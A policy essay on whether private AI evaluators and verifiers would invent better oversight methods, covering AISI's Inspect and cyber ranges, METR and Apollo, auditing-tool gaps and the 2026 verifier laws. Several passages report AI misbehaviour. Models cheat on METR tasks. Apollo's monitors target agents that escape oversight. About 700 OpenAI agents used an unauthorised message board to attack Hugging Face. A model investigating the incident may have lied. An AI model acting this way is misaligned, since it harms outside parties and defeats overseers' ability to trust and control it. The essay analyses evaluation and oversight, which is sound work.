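AISI wrote Inspect to test frontier models. A researcher supplies tasks and a scoring rule. Inspect gives the tasks to a model, which can work through many steps in an isolated computing environment, and then scores the results. It also logs what the model did and, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, includes a web-based viewer for reading the log. Researchers can run the same test on another model.

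AISI offers more than 200 ready-made tests for Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to the software. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use them, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and Anthropic built Petri on it.

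This is strong evidence against Hadfield and Clark's statement, since private evaluators preferred a government tool to what they had built or could build. Competition might not have produced Inspect. A private regulator with such software would have had reason to keep it from rivals, who would then each have had to write much the same code. AISI says most teams that attempt serious testing build the supporting infrastructure from scratch. In 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook that explains how to set up the rest of that infrastructure.

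Inspect mainly lowers the cost of testing. Researchers still have to decide which dangers to look for, and good software doesn't fix a weak test. But an evaluator that saves months of programming can use that time to write better tests, and a start-up can enter the field with less money. A regulatory market might therefore become more competitive if the government supplied the basic tools for free.

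The public sector may find this success hard to repeat. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, also founded Meridian Labs, and a government cannot count on hiring someone like him for every project.

### Cyber ranges

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. Experts usually arrange a range's weaknesses in a chain, so the model must exploit one to reach the next. AISI acknowledges that the ranges lack some defences a well-protected company would have, including people who notice an attack and respond.

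AISI turned to automated hacking tests early, partly because of limited access to models. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a member of its staff explains that companies often gave it only a short time with a new model before release, and it had to learn as much as possible in that time. While many evaluators in 2023 still graded models' answers to questions, AISI went straight to hacking challenges. It commissioned some of its own before it began adapting public ones.

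In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. A test that the best models can finish is little use for measuring how much better the next ones are, so AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, another public body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table combines these results with figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

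| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions would not behave this way. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, Zero Energy showed a large jump in ability that The Last Ones could not have.

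Without a planted route, success is more impressive but failure is harder to interpret. The two Astra models showed that the network had a way in. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have known whether that model lacked the skill or there was no way in.

The government paid for Zero Energy, and SpecterOps helped build it. The company now sells dozens of ready-made scenarios to other customers, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a thank-you from AISI for designing and building earlier ranges. In this case, the government got private engineers to build oversight technology by being their customer. AISI wanted to know what the models could do, so SpecterOps had no reason to make the test easy.

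The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". A private regulator that had paid for such a range would have had little time to recover its money. AISI can still use the range to measure the time and cost of a break-in, which both fell by about 60% between the two Astra models.

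Commercial companies also build tests like these. Hack The Box, which trains people in cybersecurity, launched a range for AI agents in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025). Irregular ran its own test, FrontierCyber, on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets".

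Irregular's result sounds less alarming than AISI's for the same model. The two may not conflict, because Irregular's hardened targets may have been tougher than AISI's network. But a government that heard from only one tester could have formed quite a different impression of the model, depending on which one it was. This supports Hadfield and Clark's case for trying several methods, as long as somebody compares the results.

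### The time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It first finds out how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, and then has the model attempt them. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

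where h is the time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model should complete about 89% of one-hour tasks but only 11% of 64-hour tasks.

The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on recognising when a model has completed a task without cheating. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable at that length. As models improve, evaluators will need harder tasks and better ways to catch cheating.

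METR has kept inventing new measures, including one, described by The Decoder, that compares the cost of AI agents with the cost of human labour. METR estimated that experts needed about 16 hours to make an already highly optimised program 1% faster, which would cost roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 a run on the same problem. It estimated that they stopped being cheaper than people between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, but stressed that the human figure was very uncertain. A developer would have little reason to pay for this measure to satisfy a regulator, but it could help a government judge how soon AI might speed up AI development.

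### Apollo's move into monitoring

Hadfield and Clark expected some non-profit testers to become companies, and Apollo has done so. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and testing, and set up a separate team to develop products.

Apollo Research's first products monitor AI agents that write software. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* describes monitors that check whether agents leak secrets, act beyond their assigned task or try to escape oversight. Apollo's researchers develop methods, its product team turns them into tools, and customers' experience helps both teams improve their work. This is close to the cycle of investment and invention that Hadfield and Clark hope for.

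Apollo's customers have good reason to want a high detection rate, because a company suffers directly when an agent leaks its passwords. In this respect, the monitoring resembles card fraud detection more than money laundering detection. Apollo might use the income to study subtler dangers, such as agents that hide their aims, which could harm people outside the company. But if customers pay mostly to prevent leaks, Apollo may also direct its engineers towards that problem.

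### What auditors need but cannot find

The tools in the inventory mostly test what a model can do or how it behaves. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of auditing work, on AI systems such as hiring software and social media algorithms. It catalogues 390 tools, from a search completed in September 2023, and draws on interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. The table shows how many tools served each part of an audit, and some served more than one.

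| Part of the audit | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing a system's performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Pressing for changes after an audit | 13 |
| Getting data or access through the system's operator | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

Auditors had plenty of tools for setting standards, but 75 of these were statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% of the standards tools included any code or data. The tools for analysing performance were more technical, and most of them measured accuracy or fairness or tried to explain a system's decisions. Practitioners doubted whether some popular methods were valid and wanted to test for other problems, such as a product not working at all.

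The gaps in the available tools were at the beginning and end of an audit. An outside auditor may not know which companies use AI or whom it affects, and databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already happened. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools for cleaning and organising the data for an audit, a task one government auditor described as 90% of the work. Many auditors wrote their own software because nothing available suited the system they were examining.

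Private regulators might fill some of these gaps. Regulators with many clients would have good reason to build software that cleans data quickly, because it would cut their costs. They would have less reason to build tools that help the public report harms or press a company to change, since their clients would be the targets. Non-profits have contributed especially to tools for discovering harms.

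Companies and outsiders also tended to build different tools. For-profit firms built 75% of the tools that provide access through a system's operator, but only 19% of those that collect data independently. A company that controls access can withdraw it or decide what auditors see. Facebook, for example, disabled the accounts of researchers who were using data donated by users to study its advertising. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about their technology.

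The study is limited evidence about today's market because its searches found mainly publicly listed, English-language tools and ended before AISI released Inspect. But the practitioners complained mainly about access, data and funding, problems that faster testing software would not solve.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried requiring companies to buy AI audits. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, these employers have had to get an independent bias audit of the software every year and publish a summary. They can choose their auditors, so the law created a small market in which companies pay the auditors who assess them.

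The city's rules specify the main calculation. An auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the software selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 60 of 200 men and 24 of 100 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

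Employers therefore paid auditors to calculate these ratios and present them in the required form. The law did not reward auditors for developing a better test of discrimination. It doesn't require them to check for bias against older or disabled applicants, or whether the software picks people who can do the job. An auditor who offered these checks would have had to charge more than competitors for work that no employer needed.

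Few employers seem to have published audits. Researchers from Cornell University and Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, had students check 391 employers in early 2024. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Many of the other employers may have been complying, because some don't use such software and employers can decide for themselves whether their software matters enough to be covered by the law. The researchers could not tell these employers from those that were breaking the law.

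The city did not do much better. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Hadfield and Clark could reply that New York's law prescribed a method instead of an outcome and did not license auditors. These are important differences from their proposal. But the law shows that a legal duty creates little demand for audits if companies don't expect anyone to enforce it. Without that demand, auditors have neither the income nor the incentive to invent better methods.

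### Testing with the tested company's money

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much an evaluator can depend on the company it examines. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board while taking a hacking test. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did.

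The investigators could not read all this themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse it. METR took no fee, but OpenAI provided $400,000 in tokens, or about $67,000 for each day of the investigation. OpenAI also raised the limit on the investigators' use of its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few small evaluators could have paid for this work. Stan links the expense to the independent verifiers planned under California's SB 813, which could face similar costs.

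The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR also could not rule out that the model had lied. If METR had used models from several companies, it could have looked for disagreements between the models. AISI's Playbook includes ways to run the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a supercomputer. A government could offer evaluators similar computing power so that they depend less on the company under investigation.

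OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It chose which dates METR could examine, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR could not run experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied much more data when they found the first set incomplete. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

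METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It admits this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. It worked under similar constraints when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including the model's raw written reasoning, but METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

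METR still invented new methods under these conditions. To find out how much data it was missing, it picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. It also devised a way to work out when agents had taken particular actions, and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Other investigators could use both methods if a company were willing to give them the records.

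Evaluators' dependence on access can therefore steer them towards inventing methods that suit the companies they test. AISI developed automated tests partly because it had so little time with each model. Evaluators will get better at testing finished models if that is mostly what companies let them do. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. In November, it described a pilot with OpenAI that gives six evaluators four months to study how OpenAI trains, tests and internally uses its models.

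Relying on a company's money can also weaken a test, even one that needs no access to the company's records. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems and could see most of the questions and answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until after OpenAI announced an impressive score in December 2024. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI to check later results. The money helped produce a better test of mathematical ability, but it made OpenAI's scores harder to trust.

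A mandatory market could help by giving private regulators fees and a legal right to the records they need. But the fees would still come from the companies they examine, and a company could switch to a regulator that asked for fewer records. The government could prevent this by setting a minimum level of access for every licensed regulator and by collecting the money for the regulators' computing itself.

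### Public money for private testers

Governments can also pay private companies to invent better tests without waiting for AI companies to want them. The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for independent AI assurance included an £11 million innovation fund. The fund is meant to support new methods, whereas Singapore's pilot mainly matched testers with clients. The roadmap also proposed work on professional standards and on auditors' access to information. An earlier government survey estimated that 524 UK firms sold some kind of AI assurance.

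The fund is small compared with the cost of testing advanced AI. It would cover the tokens for fewer than 40 investigations like METR's. It could still achieve a lot if it supported tools that many evaluators could share, such as Inspect. The practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed also wanted long-term funding to maintain existing tools, which a fund for novel ideas might not provide.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. It led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the better outside tests that companies already allow. The highest would have to give confidence even if a company were trying to deceive its auditors, and nobody yet has reliable methods for that. Brundage and his many co-authors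 want researchers to develop methods for the higher levels before governments need them.

Private investors are unlikely to pay for much of this research, because AI companies have little reason to buy an audit designed to catch them lying. A government might demand one after a serious accident or as part of a treaty, but an inventor cannot know when that will happen or whether rivals will have copied the method by then. Public or charitable funding makes the most sense for methods like these, and less for monitors that catch leaked passwords, which companies will buy anyway.

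### A small and voluntary market

Hadfield and Clark could fairly object that nobody built these tools in a regulatory market. AI companies mostly buy outside testing because they choose to, and there are few frontier developers to buy it. Even so, the private evaluator Irregular announced $80 million from investors in 2025, and Apollo, another evaluator, became a company to meet growing demand. A law that required many more companies to buy oversight would probably attract more investment, so private evaluators may well be able to invent more than they have in today's market.

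But AISI and NIST have already built some important tools, so the claim that the public sector is unlikely to build them is still wrong. A more defensible claim is that governments won't build enough of them, because AISI is unusually capable and most countries have nothing like it.

A mandate would also change who buys oversight. Companies that volunteer for testing often want to learn about their models, or at least to look responsible. A mandate would add companies that would rather not know about their models' faults, and they would look for the cheapest regulator that kept them within the law. Spending on oversight could rise a great deal while the average customer cared less about finding faults.

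## What the 2026 laws on independent AI verifiers reward

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to put a voluntary form of regulatory markets into law. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 lets the state approve private AI verifiers, but it gives companies little reason to hire one and gives verifiers little reason to get better at finding faults.

### What California enacted

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for removing them. The law sets no date for the first designation, so California may have no IVOs until well after that.

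Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

This condition stops a company from paying extra for a favourable report, though the company can still hire a different IVO next year. It also seems to stop the company from paying the IVO a bounty for each fault it finds.

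No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This provision may add little, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety practices. It also does not mention IVOs, so an audit by someone else might count equally.

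Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes changes to its governance, funding or application. It need not include the number of faults the IVO found or an estimate of the number it missed.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. They must also tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked access. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register.

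AB 1405 also requires auditors to file the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, and the agency will publish these filings. An auditor that claimed to catch 80% of faults would have to explain how it knew. But auditors could redact trade secrets, and they could avoid the requirement by making no such claims.

### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

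The 2025 bill offered companies much more. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but deploys them anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. If the software were certified, the victim's family could not hold the company liable.

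Such a shield would have given makers a reason to buy a certificate, but no reason to pay more for a verifier that finds more faults. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost its maker $20 million in damages, an expected loss of $2 million. With the shield, any certificate saves the maker the full $2 million, whether the verifier finds 50% of faults or 80%. Without the shield, and provided the maker fixes what is found, a verifier that finds 50% saves $1 million and one that finds 80% saves $1.6 million, so the maker would pay up to $600,000 more for the better verifier.

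Lawmakers first weakened the shield to a presumption of due care that a victim could rebut, and later removed it. This reduced demand for verifiers, but companies that still want one have more reason to choose a good one. That reason does not apply to harms that courts are unlikely to make the company pay for.

The 2025 bill might also have encouraged better methods by letting the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if new technology had made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law names neither as a ground for removing an IVO. The agency must instead consider matters such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence, which might include using outdated methods.

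Another useful idea was dropped from the bill in the summer of 2026. The June version, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether an AI system met the legal minimum, while IVOs would have checked whether it substantially exceeded that minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". The commission could also have run pilot programmes to test how well its standards worked.

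The higher standard would have given demanding verifiers something extra to sell, and Hadfield and Clark's scheme gives them no such extra. Lawmakers replaced the commission with the existing agency, as the digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The enacted text has neither the two sets of standards nor the pilots.

### How much of a regulatory market remains

| Feature | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | California's laws | What California's version rewards |
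|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory purchase | Every target must hire a private regulator | Companies can choose to hire an IVO | Neither better detection nor cheaper assessment |
| Outcomes set by government | Private regulators must achieve them | The agency sets criteria for IVOs but no safety outcomes for AI | Neither |
| Competition | Licensed private regulators compete on cost and efficiency | Companies can choose among IVOs and pay them | Mainly cheaper assessment |
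| Tests of the verifier's own detection | Government checks samples of results and may run stress tests | None required | Neither |
| Loss of designation | For failing to achieve the outcomes | For matters such as dishonesty, conflicts of interest or doubtful competence | Better detection, but only weakly |

The missing outcomes are the most serious departure from the proposal. Without outcome targets, an IVO can hardly lose its designation for failing to meet them, so the threat of losing a licence cannot prevent a race to the bottom.

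California also steers verifiers towards established methods. Under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, and let companies reuse audits they bought for other purposes if those audits meet its requirements. Both provisions should make assessment cheaper. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. This protects clients from eccentric auditors, but a newly invented method won't yet be widely recognised. Inventors would have the most freedom where no standard exists, which is probably still the case for the most serious risks from frontier models.

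### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for verifiers by making frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue hire an independent auditor every year. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, state officials can read their reports, and developers must publish summaries. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws.

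But the auditors mainly check whether a developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. An auditor could do this perfectly and still miss a danger that the framework doesn't mention. The law therefore guarantees auditors an income but doesn't directly reward them for getting better at detecting dangers. Since developers choose their auditors, many will probably look for a cheap one.

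Virginia has only ordered a study. The original bill would have had a state agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The final law instead requires the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, and the governor signed it in April (Fathom, 2026).

Virginia's law currently rewards neither better detection nor cheaper assessment. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk are available and how people now judge whether safeguards work. These are good questions to settle before licensing anyone. The legislature allotted $25,000 to the study, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026),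 and set a deadline of 1 November 2026.

The Great American AI Act came closer to a regulatory market than any of these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a draft for comment on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, would license IVOs, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one.

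An IVO would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework kept catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second task would give IVOs more room to look for dangers the developer missed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI could revoke the licence of an IVO with obsolete methods. CAISI would also evaluate AI systems itself, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It could compare its findings with an IVO's, although the summary doesn't mention any duty to do so.

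However, nobody could sue an IVO over losses caused by a model it had audited, whereas the risk of being sued probably encourages financial auditors to find errors. The draft would reward better detection if CAISI used its power to revoke licences, but otherwise IVOs would compete mainly on price.

Congress has not enacted any of this. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 4 December, the June draft was no longer among the three serious frontier AI bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described as under consideration.

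These three are the MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, so public officials could have a larger role in judging AI systems. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The White House may create demand for private auditors sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Developers that meet this deadline will have chosen their auditors a year before California has to publish its criteria for a good auditor.

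### Can a market of verifiers keep pace with AI?

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues that government cannot keep pace with AI and that companies cannot be trusted to assess their own work, so it favours a "competitive marketplace" of licensed verifiers. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also supported the bill, telling lawmakers that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

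This is a good argument for keeping detailed tests out of legislation, but it doesn't show that private verifiers would update their tests faster than a public body would. AISI, for example, built harder cyber ranges without pressure from a competitor.

Fathom's market also needs enough competitors. In 2025, Fathom told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify as certifiers, and that it was one of them. Fathom is a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, but it would still have had an interest in who could certify. When the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed AB 1405, they called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". A licence might encourage new firms to enter, but only if they expected clients.

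The Senate committee warned of a race to the bottom and doubted that the attorney general could monitor certifiers continuously. The enacted law gives that job to a different agency and adds rules on independence, but it doesn't require the agency to recheck any of an IVO's work. The agency may also have little money for rechecking. In 2025 it estimated that running the auditor register alone, under an earlier version of AB 1405, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

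The Chamber of Commerce also worried about expertise, arguing that the proposed commission's seven members could not know enough to judge AI in medicine, finance and every other field. The agency will instead convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring knowledge the state lacks, but their employers will have a say in the criteria for the organisations that assess them.

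Other critics want to make assessment compulsory. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the research group FAR.AI urged the Senate to require independent audits under standards set by government. Such a mandate would provide the buyers and outcomes that California's law lacks, but the government would still have to find out which auditors were any good.

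Independent researchers are not confident in the available methods. Stan quotes Sean O hEigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said after METR's investigation at OpenAI that the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concluded in November that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was more favourable to the 2025 bill but warned against deciding too early who should certify companies.

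These doubts are a reason to try several methods, as Hadfield and Clark propose. They also make it risky to designate IVOs based on their qualifications and written plans, because well-qualified people may be using methods that don't work.

In June 2026 Anthropic, whose models such evaluators would assess, called for compulsory independent evaluation, with government money or a shared fund helping to pay evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators could publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report. A shared fund would give evaluators less reason to please a particular client, especially if someone other than the developer chose them.

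### Provisions that would test the claim

Four provisions would show whether verifiers were getting better at detection. The laws in California, Illinois and Virginia contain at most part of one.

| Provision | Nearest equivalent in these laws |
|---|---|
| Faults planted to test verifiers | None |
| Back-checks of verifiers' work | None, though AB 1405 makes auditors keep their evidence for ten years |
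| Published detection rates | None, though AB 1405 makes auditors explain any claims about accuracy |
| Standards that rise as methods improve | SB 813 makes the agency regularly revise its criteria to reflect new technology and best practices |

California could probably add the first of these without new legislation, because the criteria in SB 813 are a minimum and the agency can require any documents it needs to verify an application. The agency wouldn't need any AI company to cooperate. It could take a model that anyone can download, train copies of it to misbehave in hidden ways, and ask each applicant to find the faults.

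With 40 planted faults, the agency could tell an IVO that finds 50% of them from one that finds 80%. It would need about 180 to tell 60% from 70%. It would also need new faults each year, because IVOs would learn to look for the old ones.

If the agency published the results, companies that wanted to know about their faults could choose the best IVO. The agency could then raise the required rate to the highest that at least two IVOs had achieved. If three IVOs found 50%, 65% and 80% of the planted faults one year, the minimum for the next year could be 65%. The weakest IVO would have to improve or leave, and the other two could still compete.

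Back-checks would be harder to arrange. They helped expose false readings in Gujarat, where the law already required plants to undergo audits, but California's agency cannot make an AI company undergo one. It might instead designate only IVOs whose contracts allow an occasional second assessment. Some companies would refuse to sign such a contract, and those that agreed might have the least to hide. The state would also have to pay for the second assessments, or for rewards to IVOs that missed nothing.

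A public laboratory such as CAISI could take the same planted-fault test as the IVOs every year. If the IVOs improved faster than the laboratory on a similar budget, that would support Hadfield and Clark's claim. If the IVOs' prices fell while their detection rates stayed the same, competition would only have made assessment cheaper.
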